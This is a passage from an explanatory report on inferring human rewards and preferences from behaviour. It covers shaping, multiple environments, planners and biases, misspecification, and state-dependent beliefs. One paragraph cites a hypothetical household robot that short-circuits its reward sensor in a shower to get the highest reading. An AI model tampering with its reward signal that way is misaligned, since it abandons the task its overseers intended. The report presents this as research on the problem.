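Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange a person's life this freely, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the simulated occupant, five squares were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 on its worst square. After 25 mazes, each chosen to shrink the set of remaining possible rewards as much as possible, the error on the worst square was about 0.27. With 25 random mazes it was 0.97,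 a level the chosen mazes reached after 16. The random mazes also seemed to stop helping after a while. That matters for human data, because the environments people encounter in everyday life aren't chosen to be informative.

### The blocked door again

Tomas has a discount factor of 0.9. With the clinic door open, his behaviour fits the place reward and every shaped version of it. When somebody blocks the door, the observer sees him set out on 50% of mornings, as the place reward predicts. This rules out the trip reward and the habit reward, under which he would set out on over 99.9% and 71% of mornings respectively.

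The same observation rules out almost all of the rest of the family. Any reward that fits the open-door behaviour is the place reward shaped with some potential h. Any reward that fits the blocked-door behaviour is the place reward shaped with some potential k, using the blocked-door transitions. A reward that fits both must give the same number either way. For staying at home, this requires

0.9 h(home) − h(home) = 0.9 k(home) − k(home)

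so h(home) = k(home). For setting out, it requires

0.9 h(clinic) − h(home) = 0.9 k(home) − k(home)

Replacing k(home) with h(home) and cancelling gives h(clinic) = h(home), which means the potential must be constant. A constant potential c adds 0.9c − c = −0.1c to every reward, so the observer now knows that a day at the clinic is worth exactly 1 more to Tomas than a day at home. The observer still can't determine the added constant, but it doesn't affect Tomas's choices.

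### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues proved the general result for the maximum-entropy model. Suppose an observer knows the full policies of two people who share a reward function, or of one person in two environments. Let γ₁ and P₁ be the discount factor and transition probabilities in the first case, and γ₂ and P₂ in the second. The condition concerns functions h and k for which

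h(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s,a) h(s′) = k(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s,a) k(s′)

in every state s and for every action a. If this is possible only when h or k is constant, then at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping: the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward. Unlike in Amin and Singh's setting, the scale of the reward is known too, because the known amount of noise supplies a unit.

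The condition is hard to check by eye, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a count of independent equations. With S states and A actions, the equation above stands for S × A equations in 2S unknowns, the values of h and k. The additive constant always leaves one degree of freedom, so the reward is identified if and only if 2S − 1 of the equations are independent. Tomas has four equations, three of them independent, which is just enough. With three people or environments the requirement is 3S − 1, and each additional one adds S.

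The two environments don't need to be unusual for the condition to hold. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and it held for every pair. It also held in a 100-square grid where the environments differed only in how often a move went astray (40% or 20% of the time), and their algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant.

But the environments do need to differ enough for the difference to show in practice. Cao and colleagues warn that a system of equations can satisfy the condition and still magnify small errors in the data. If the clinic door jams one time in a hundred instead of always being blocked, the condition still holds. Under the place reward, the maximum-entropy model then predicts that Tomas will set out from home on 71.0% of mornings and stay at the clinic on 71.2%. Under the trip reward, it predicts 71.7% and 70.0%.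 Those differences would take about 20 years of daily records to reach two standard errors. If the door were always blocked, a couple of weeks of records would be enough to tell the rewards apart.

### What no number of environments reveals

Some features of the world, like the weather or the stock market, change regardless of what a person does. Rolland and colleagues call these exogenous variables. They proved that when the state includes such a variable, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant.

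Tomas's feelings about rain show why. It rains whatever he does, so a bonus of 5 for every rainy day adds the same amount to the value of every plan and changes none of his choices. This holds in every environment where he can't affect the weather. The ambiguity is harmless until somebody offers him a house in a drier town, when the observer needs to know how he feels about rain.

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to resolve the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues show that data from two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if watching someone in the third would add no new information about the reward. They simulated walkers pushed by wind on a 400-state grid. Adding walkers in different winds narrowed the range of possible rewards up to the fourth walker, and further walkers added nothing. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it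 gave the right policy in winds that none of the four had faced.

Rolland and colleagues found the same in a standard economic model of a firm that invests in equipment while its productivity rises and falls at random. Identifying the firm's reward required 799 independent equations, and two environments supplied only 552. The data still determined how the firm would act if its productivity varied much more than in either environment. To identify the reward completely, they added an assumption, as was done with the tram survey. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment.

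### Patience as a second environment

Watching a second person with the same rewards but a different discount factor can replace watching the first person in a second environment. Suppose Tomas has an impatient twin whose γ is 0.5. With the door open, the place reward predicts that the twin will set out from home on 62% of mornings, the trip reward 99%, and the habit reward 71%. According to Rolland and colleagues, a difference in patience identifies the reward if the available actions lead to sufficiently different places. Under the same condition, one person's behaviour is enough to recover a reward that depends only on the state.

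Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. From one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. This is the helpful side of Skalse and Abate's result about the gym-goer, since rewards that lead to the same behavior under one way of discounting can lead to different behavior under another.

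It is hard to find two people who are known to want the same things and differ only in patience, but observing one person as a deadline approaches can serve the same purpose. If Tomas's last day is known in advance, his choice on that day depends only on that day's reward, because he has no future to plan for. The day before, he plans one day ahead. Cao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a record of such choices identifies an unchanging reward up to a constant, and for Tomas two days are enough. But the observer must know how much Tomas values ending up in each place, and few real deadlines leave a person with no future to plan for.

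So far the observer has known the discount factor, γ. With the door open, Tomas's behaviour doesn't reveal it, because his choices depend only on γ multiplied by how much more he values a day at the clinic than a day at home. He would set out on 71% of mornings if γ were 0.9 and the difference in value were 1, and also if γ were 0.45 and the difference were 2.

Blocking the door also distinguishes the patient Tomas from the less patient Tomas who likes the clinic more, provided he is at the clinic when it is blocked and can still get out. If he leaves, he can never come back, so how readily he leaves depends on how much he cares about distant days. In the maximum-entropy model, the patient Tomas, with γ at 0.9, stays on about 96% of days, while the less patient one stays on about 78%. The observer can learn about patience this way because the blocked door affects Tomas's future but not his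 reward today.

### Other people as the environment

In a game, the other players are part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, as poachers do to ranger patrols. The follower chooses noisily, and the relative probability of each action rises exponentially with its expected reward. The leader wants to learn the follower's rewards in order to choose a better strategy.

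Suppose rangers patrol the north of a reserve on half of all days and the south on the other half, and a poacher splits his visits evenly. He might not care about rangers and get a reward of 1 from either site. Or he might get 4 from an unguarded site and −2 from a guarded one, which also averages 1. If the rangers move to the north on 90% of days, the first kind of poacher still splits his visits evenly. The second kind expects −1.4 in the north and 3.4 in the south, so he goes south more than 99% of the time. Nobody could have predicted which would happen from a record of the even patrol, however long.

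Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games a leader who never varies their strategy can't guarantee finding a nearly optimal one, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm instead chooses strategies based on what the responses will reveal. After K rounds, the leader's shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can beat that rate in the hardest games. The drawback is that the rangers must sometimes patrol in ways that are useful mainly for learning.

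*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2017)* argues that when a person and a machine cooperate in a single environment, the person can help the machine learn what they want, but the ambiguity remains. The paper's remedy is also to vary the task.

### What the theorems take for granted

Researchers can rarely arrange the environments they need. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and Rawat and Rust note that the tax has varied too little for anyone to estimate the effect of a cut directly from past data. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict behaviour under lower ones. Data from a second environment would make this kind of prediction more reliable. Rolland and colleagues point out that economic conditions change all the time, and that one person who adapts to a changing environment is as useful as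 several people in different ones. These changes affect some conditions and leave others fixed, so how much ambiguity remains depends on which changes happen to occur. It may be small for predicting behaviour under similar changes, and large for predicting behaviour under a change that has never occurred.

The transition probabilities can also be wrong. If the observer estimates them from data, random errors can make two environments look different enough when they are not, so Rolland and colleagues add a safety margin that grows with the size of the errors. A worse problem arises if the observer knows that the door is blocked and Tomas does not. Tomas keeps setting out on 71% of mornings, so the observer calculates the habit reward and concludes that he likes setting out for its own sake. The calculation gives a single, precise answer, and nothing in the data shows that it is wrong.

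The observer can partly test the assumption that the reward stays the same in both environments. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 equations and 20 unknowns, so if a person's tastes changed between the environments, usually no single reward would fit both. If the observer drops the assumption and lets the rewards differ freely, each environment has its own full family of possible rewards, and observing the second does not narrow the family for the first.

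The assumption can also fail without leaving evidence in Tomas's behavior. If getting into the clinic and finding the door shut can carry different rewards, potential shaping in its next-state form fits the blocked mornings as well as the open ones, for any h. Blocking more doors therefore leaves the set of possible rewards as wide as it was at the start. The rewards in the set all imply the same behavior, but they differ on whether Tomas enjoys being at the clinic or only arriving there. Watching someone with the same rewards but less patience would reveal the difference, if such a person could be found.

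Mistakes about the noise level matter less if the noise is the same everywhere. The scale of the reward is then undetermined, as is the constant, but the set of possible rewards is still small, and all of them rank Tomas's options the same way.

If the noise changes with the environment, an error in one estimate carries over to others. Suppose Tomas tried the blocked door on 60% of mornings. At the usual noise level, this implies that setting out is worth about 0.41 more to him than staying in. If a blocked door flusters him and doubles the noise, the figure is 0.81. The observer then has to revise the estimate of how much he values the clinic, because his behaviour when the door is open fixes only the combined value of the trip and what follows. Rolland and colleagues show that their results also hold for a broad class of alternatives to the exponential formula, but they leave open whether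 any of these describes real people better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely free of error.

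## What if people make mistakes the observer does not know about?

The results about extra environments all assume that the observer knows how a person turns wants into actions. But people put things off, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, and nobody has a complete list of such mistakes. An observer who has to work out both the wants and the mistakes from the same behaviour can explain any action as a mistake. Without some assumption about the mistakes, behaviour places no limit on what the person might want.

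### Any reward fits any behaviour

Nadia eats cake after dinner every night, although there is always fruit in the kitchen. The obvious explanation is that she prefers cake and chooses what she prefers. But she might eat cake out of habit, regardless of what she wants. She might even prefer fruit and always choose the option she likes less. Seeing her eat cake on more nights would not be evidence against this last explanation, absurd as it sounds.

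Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this puzzle into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which maps the reward function to behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with that reward function and planner would act exactly as π describes. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows the whole policy from the start. The observer can then predict every action, so watching for longer adds nothing. The only task left is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

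They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. If Nadia is a creature of habit, she has this planner, and it fits her behaviour whether she loves cake, hates it or cares only about stamp collecting.

In the cake example, suppose Nadia prefers either cake or fruit and has one of four planners: she takes what she prefers, she takes the opposite, she always takes cake, or she always takes fruit. That makes eight pairs of reward and planner. Her taking cake every night rules out four of them. She prefers cake in two of the remaining pairs and fruit in the other two, so an observer who began by giving all eight pairs the same probability ends with even odds on what she prefers, as before. The pair is partially identified, since we can rule out a fruit-lover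 who takes what she prefers. The reward on its own is not even partially identified, because its identified set still contains both preferences.

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 70% chance that Nadia takes what she prefers, and a 10% chance of each other planner. She would then eat cake every night with probability 80% if she prefers cake and 20% if she prefers fruit, so seeing her do this raises the observer's belief that she prefers cake from 50% to 80%. The rise depends entirely on the 70%, which nothing in Nadia's behaviour could confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind *normative assumptions*. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

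Observing Nadia in more environments does not help. Someone could hide the cake, raise its price or serve it at breakfast, and the observer would see what she does in each case, but the habit planner would reproduce the longer record just as well. Blocking the clinic door was informative about Tomas only because the observer already knew how competently he would respond.

### What a helper stands to lose

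Suppose a helper must choose Nadia's next ten desserts without knowing whether she prefers cake or fruit. Each dessert is worth 1 to her if it is the kind she prefers and 0 otherwise. If the helper serves cake on k nights and fruit on the rest, the plan's *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best plan, is 10 − k if she prefers cake and k if she prefers fruit. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, and no plan can guarantee a regret below 5, half of the worst possible.

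Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the general version for machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the fault changes so that the readings stay the same. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a fixed total, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

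Armstrong and Mindermann applied this bound to human behaviour, replacing the faulty sensor with an unknown planner. A referee of the conference version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), objected that the theorem was hardly new and advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity. The referee seems right, because the bound covers the worst case over every imaginable reward and doesn't give the probability that a sensible guess about Nadia would be that wrong.

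### Why the shortest description does not help

Theorems of this kind are usually no longer an obstacle once we assume that simpler hypotheses are more likely. Manski objected to Occam's razor on the grounds that simplicity has no agreed meaning. Armstrong and Mindermann gave it a precise meaning and asked whether the razor would then work. They defined the complexity of a thing as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

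Start with any pair that fits Nadia's behaviour. A program that writes out her planner and her reward needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, and it will write out her policy. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. In the other direction, a few instructions are enough to turn the policy into any of these three pairs:

| Account of Nadia | Planner | Reward | What a helper who believed it would do |
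|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Leave everything as it is |
| Perverse | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Stop her doing what she does |
| Creature of habit | Returns her actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

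Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. All three are about as short as the policy, so they are among the shortest pairs that fit.

The real Nadia is probably more complicated. Suppose she would like to eat less sugar but gives in when the tin is open on the counter, especially after a long day. To describe her accurately, we would need to know how much she cares about sugar, how strongly the open tin tempts her and how much tiredness adds. We would also need to know which slices were mistakes and which were treats she was right to enjoy, but her policy shows only which slices she ate.

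Suppose, for illustration, that the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, the contented account adds 50, and the true account, which includes information about Nadia's mistakes, adds 500. A common way to formalise Occam's razor is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. The contented account would then start out 2⁴⁵⁰ times as likely as the true one, and since both predict her behaviour perfectly, no evidence would reduce that ratio.

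Even an observer who found the true pair of planner and reward could not use simplicity to distinguish it from a pair with the opposite rewards. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs back before planning, the new pair produces the same behaviour and takes only a few more bits to describe. Under the new pair, though, Nadia wants the opposite of everything she actually wants.

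### How much of this is proved?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, and that every pair has a negated twin of similar length. Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account of Nadia is a single character and every other account is enormously long. The proofs therefore apply to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign or searching for the largest number are short. The researcher has to judge how short these steps must be. This seems a minor weakness, because they are short in the programming languages people use.

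They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is longer. A proof would need an exact definition of a reasonable account of human wants and mistakes, and anyone who had one would already have solved most of the problem. Their support for the conjecture is mostly qualitative. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants were divided over which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple theory of human rationality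 for centuries without agreeing on one. This is weaker evidence, since a simple theory could exist that nobody has found.

One referee called the assumption behind this step strong and unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' reply. Another complained that the paper contained no human data, although it was about human irrationality.

Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does not pick out the right answer. Suppose the shortest way to describe Nadia's behaviour is to describe what she really wants and how she really errs. Her true pair would then be about as short as her policy, but the three pairs in the table are too, which makes them tie. We need the conjecture only to conclude that simplicity favours the wrong answer.

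Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Including a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalize the habit account, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Some people suggested that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that an observer could use the habit account in some situations and the contented account in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

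### Copying people and improving on them

This ambiguity matters to someone who wants to do better for Nadia than she does for herself, but not to someone who only wants to imitate her, because all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point in 2015 with what he called the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table listing what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considered the problem wide open despite its name.

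Christiano thought people behave rationally enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, for a simple model of their errors to work. He doubted that this would extend to designing a city or running a company. A perfectly accurate model of a person produces a perfect copy of that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a machine needs a separate account of which behaviour to discard, and predictive accuracy can't supply one. He therefore called the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

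### Learning the mistakes from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to reduce errors in the model of the person. Researchers can add known biases by hand or try to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested the second approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

They simulated people moving around mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also came in a version with random noise. A neural network represented the planner, and the researchers adjusted the network and the guessed rewards until together they reproduced the observed behaviour. They then computed the best plan for the guessed rewards and measured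 how much true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem made extra assumptions necessary, and every method assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar mazes. One method also used 7,000 mazes with known rewards to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another assumed that people are close to optimal, and first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner.

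| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone as a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Treat everyone as Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from no particular starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The network trained with no starting point correctly predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves in new mazes, compared with 63.6% for the network that started from perfect planning. Yet the rewards inferred alongside the first network were nearly useless. As Christiano's argument would lead us to expect, the model that predicted better gave less information about what the person wanted.

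Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues were cautious about this result. When the person was a perfect planner, a method with exact planning earned 98.1%, against 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learning methods that worked. The neural network lost more through its approximations than it gained by adapting. However, the exact method was much more fragile and earned only 8.7% when the person chose with Boltzmann noise. The experiment used only simulated people, and most of them were close to optimal, as one of the learning methods assumed.

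### When known mistakes help

Mistakes can help an observer infer people's preferences if the observer knows what kind of mistakes they are. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic with one of four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would sometimes leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching this driver removed about half of the observer's initial uncertainty, provided the observer knew how far ahead the driver planned.

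They found the same pattern in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. Given enough data, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they simulated made behaviour more informative, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. The reason is similar to why noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. Perfect planners who want different things often act the same way, while people with a weakness may give in to it only when they want something badly enough.

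Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the observer's initial guess. In their example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they never notice a large one further off. The observer concludes that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. An observer who knew the type of bias, but not its exact strength, often did better than one using the Boltzmann model.

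The study used simulations partly because researchers would have nothing to check their answers against in an experiment with real people. Researchers could ask people what they want, but they could trust the replies only if they knew which biases affect self-reports.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

How much a wrong model of human behavior matters depends on whether small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a mostly hopeful answer.

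They first proved a discouraging result for tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any data set and any assumed model of the person, there is a true model almost indistinguishable from the assumed one under which the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, and Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice. They then showed that under a smoothness condition the expected squared error in the reward is at most

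(2 / c) × the average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition requires that raising the value of chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. It fails in some simple navigation problems.

To check this on real behaviour, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers built a series of models, ranging from a nearly perfect pilot to a close imitation of the players, and used each to infer where the players were trying to land. The error shrank gradually as the models became more like the players. But the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, a single number that the researchers had set themselves. They also assumed that unlimited data would determine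 the reward uniquely. The experiment therefore shows that a slightly wrong model causes only small errors once other assumptions have removed the ambiguity.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, dropped the assumption of a unique reward and reached a much bleaker conclusion. They also changed the measure of error so that two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. This avoids treating a reward and its double as different, or two tiny but opposite rewards as nearly the same.

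For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can then produce a very large error in the reward. If Nadia were Boltzmann-rational and preferred cake by 0.001, she would choose cake on 50.025% of nights. If she preferred fruit by 0.001, she would choose cake on 49.975%. These policies are almost identical even though the preferences are opposite. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't prevent this, because potential shaping can make the numbers as large as we like without making the preference any stronger.

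Small errors about patience are just as dangerous. Suppose Tomas's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer thinks it is 0.89. The observer could then fit his behaviour perfectly with a reward of 178 for going to the clinic, about −21 for each day he stays there, about −199 for leaving and 0 for staying at home. Under this reward, going to the clinic and staying is worth about 8 with a discount factor of 0.89, but about −11 with his actual discount factor. Someone who used this reward and his actual discount factor to plan for him would therefore keep him at home.

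The same thing happens when people have mistaken beliefs about how the world works. Suppose the bus passenger who was indifferent at an 80% arrival rate gains 100 from arriving and loses 400 when the bus turns back. At an arrival rate of 79%, they lose 5 on average by setting out. Skalse and Abate prove that no method based on the usual models can guarantee a small error when the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong. A wrong noise level causes no error by their measure, which ignores scale.

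Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique reward, which they say is false in most real cases. The two papers are still compatible. If the observer assumes that Tomas's reward depends only on where he is, the mistaken discount factor leads to an estimate that a day at the clinic is worth 1.011 more than a day at home, when the true figure is 1. The large errors arise because the data leave open a wide variety of rewards, including the strange one with 178 in it. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set would have to include the true reward. Nobody could check that from behaviour, so the accuracy of the result again depends on a normative assumption.

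### What economists do with inconsistent choices

Economists ran into this problem when experiments showed that people's choices shift with details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a list. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options without any model of the planner. One option ranks above another if people never choose the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose Nadia chooses cake over fruit in the evening but fruit over cake when she orders dessert in the morning, and never chooses crackers when either is available. Cake and fruit then both rank above crackers, but neither ranks above the other.

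The result is a partial ranking that leaves options unranked where Nadia's choices conflict. An analyst can make it more complete by discarding choices that look like mistakes, such as those made after misreading a label, but must justify this with evidence from outside the choices. The system also makes a normative assumption, though few people would object to it. If Nadia took cake in all circumstances, the system would rank cake above fruit, which excludes the perverse fruit-lover from the start.

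Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that choices can reveal mistakes if we assume something about what people care about. Suppose a fair coin has landed tails five times, and someone pays more for a ticket that wins on heads than for one that wins the same prize on tails. If they care only about the money, they wrongly believe heads is more likely, but if they enjoy betting on heads, they have made no mistake.

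Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant came closest to the machine-learning approach in a 2012 paper. They assumed that each person has one underlying ranking of the options, which some mental process distorts in different ways on different occasions. They then looked for every ranking that could have produced the observed choices through that process. In this report's terms, they fixed a family of planners and worked out the identified set of preferences.

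Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay, also in 2012, did this for people who don't notice all their options. They assumed that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what else the person notices. Suppose Nadia picks cake when the table holds cake, fruit and cheese, but picks cheese once the fruit is gone. She must have noticed the fruit, since removing it changed her choice, and so she prefers cake to fruit. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking can also go wrong when people overlook options. If the fruit bowl instead always stood behind the cake tin, where Nadia never saw it, their rule would rank cake above fruit even if she preferred fruit.

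## Can what people want be separated from what they believe?

Ines takes an umbrella to work when carrying it is a nuisance of less than 2, and otherwise leaves it at home. She makes no mistakes in weighing that nuisance against the risk of getting wet, but an observer doesn't know how likely she thinks rain is. She may put the chance at 20% and the harm of getting wet at 10, or the chance at 80% and the harm at 2.5. Both give an expected harm of 2. Any nonzero probability p fits her behaviour if the harm is 2/p.

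One morning she has heavy bags, so carrying the umbrella is a nuisance of 5. An assistant with weather radar knows that it will rain. If getting wet is a harm of 10, the assistant should tell her to take the umbrella. If it is a harm of 2.5, she is better off without it. Her habits don't help the assistant decide, because under both explanations she would leave the umbrella at home.

Watching her under different skies narrows the range. Suppose she puts up with a nuisance of up to 4 when the clouds are dark. If getting wet is equally bad every morning, she must think rain is twice as likely under dark clouds as under the usual sky. Since no probability can exceed 100%, this rules out the 80% explanation, which would require a 160% chance of rain, and means the harm is at least 4. If she chooses while it is already pouring, the most nuisance she will accept equals the harm. But people often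 have to choose before they know the outcome, as when they buy insurance or agree to surgery.

### What a bet measures

The traditional way to measure a belief on its own is to offer a bet. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage built theories of probability on this idea between the 1920s and the 1950s. An experimenter could offer Ines a choice between a ticket that pays €10 if it rains and one that pays €10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If she is indifferent when 20% of the balls are red, she apparently thinks there is a 20% chance of rain.

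This works only if €10 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Economists call the ways things could turn out *states*, and call utility *state-dependent* if the value of an outcome varies with the state. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that choices between bets reveal beliefs only if the researcher assumes utility is not state-dependent. It lists insurance, legal judgments, property purchases and medical decisions as areas where this assumption often fails.

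Without the assumption, almost any belief fits. Let p(s) be the probability a person gives to state s, and u(s,x) the value to them of outcome x in that state. An option that leads to outcome f(s) in state s is then worth

Σ p(s) u(s, f(s))

Now choose any other probabilities q(s), none of them zero, and replace each utility with p(s)u(s,x)/q(s). The option is worth

Σ q(s) × p(s) u(s, f(s)) / q(s) = Σ p(s) u(s, f(s))

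The q(s) cancel, so every option keeps its value and the person makes the same choices. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) states the result for two states, where any belief strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same preferences. This holds even if money is worth the same in every state under one of the explanations that fit.

Moving Ines's belief from 20% to 80% means dividing the value of everything on wet days by 4 and multiplying the value of everything on dry days by 4. Getting wet is again a harm of 2.5. A nuisance of c now counts as c/4 on a wet day and 4c on a dry day, so its expected size is 0.8 × c/4 + 0.2 × 4c = c. Bets could have ruled out the first 80% explanation, in which a nuisance counts the same in any weather, but they cannot rule out this one.

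The rescaling never changes how outcomes rank within a single state, so an assistant that was certain of rain would give the same advice under the rescaled 80% explanation as under the 20% one. But an assistant is usually uncertain. Suppose it puts the chance of rain at 50%. Under the 20% explanation, carrying the umbrella has a harm of 4 and leaving it at home has an expected harm of 5, so she should take it. Under the rescaled explanation, the expected harm is 8.5 if she takes it and 1.25 if she leaves it, so she should leave it.

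### The surgeon's wife

State-dependent utility is the natural assumption in some cases, even if it may seem far-fetched that a dry day could matter so much more to Ines than a wet one. Robert Aumann described one such case in his 1971 correspondence with Savage, which includes the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops it in detail. In the example, Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife is gravely ill. An operation will either cure her or kill her, and she wants his expert opinion of her chances before she decides.

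Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife is as likely to recover as to die, and that money would be worth a fifth as much to him if she died. He is then indifferent between receiving €10 if she recovers and €50 if she dies. A decision theorist who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way concludes that he thinks recovery is five times as likely as death, which would put her chance of recovery at 83%.

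An observer can sometimes tell from a person's bets that they are not a reliable guide to his beliefs. In one of Baccelli's versions, Mr. Smith values money at face value if his wife lives, but if she dies he becomes cautious and values any sum at its square root. He again thinks the chances are even. Suppose he can choose between winning €100 if she dies and winning €100 if another event happens, which has a 10% chance and can occur only if she recovers. He values the first bet at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second at 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think the 10% event is more likely than her death. With a prize of €9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, and he seems to think the opposite. Savage's theory requires a person's bets to imply the same beliefs whatever the prize, so an observer would know that the method had failed. The bets of the husband for whom every euro loses four-fifths of its value meet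 this requirement, and an observer would infer precise but incorrect probabilities from them.

According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), Savage wrote back that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it", at least until somebody found something better. The paper describes the problem as still open and says that most proposed solutions need data beyond ordinary choices.

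Karni and Schmeidler (1980) made one of the first proposals in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. A later note with the same title describes a person as having two sets of preferences, one over ordinary bets and one over imaginary lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an outcome. The two must agree within each state. Mr. Smith might be asked to imagine an even chance of his wife living or dying, and to compare €10 if she lives with €50 if she dies. If he is indifferent, money is worth a fifth as much to him if she dies, since the imaginary odds are fixed. The observer can then correct his real bets for this and find that he thinks her chances are even.

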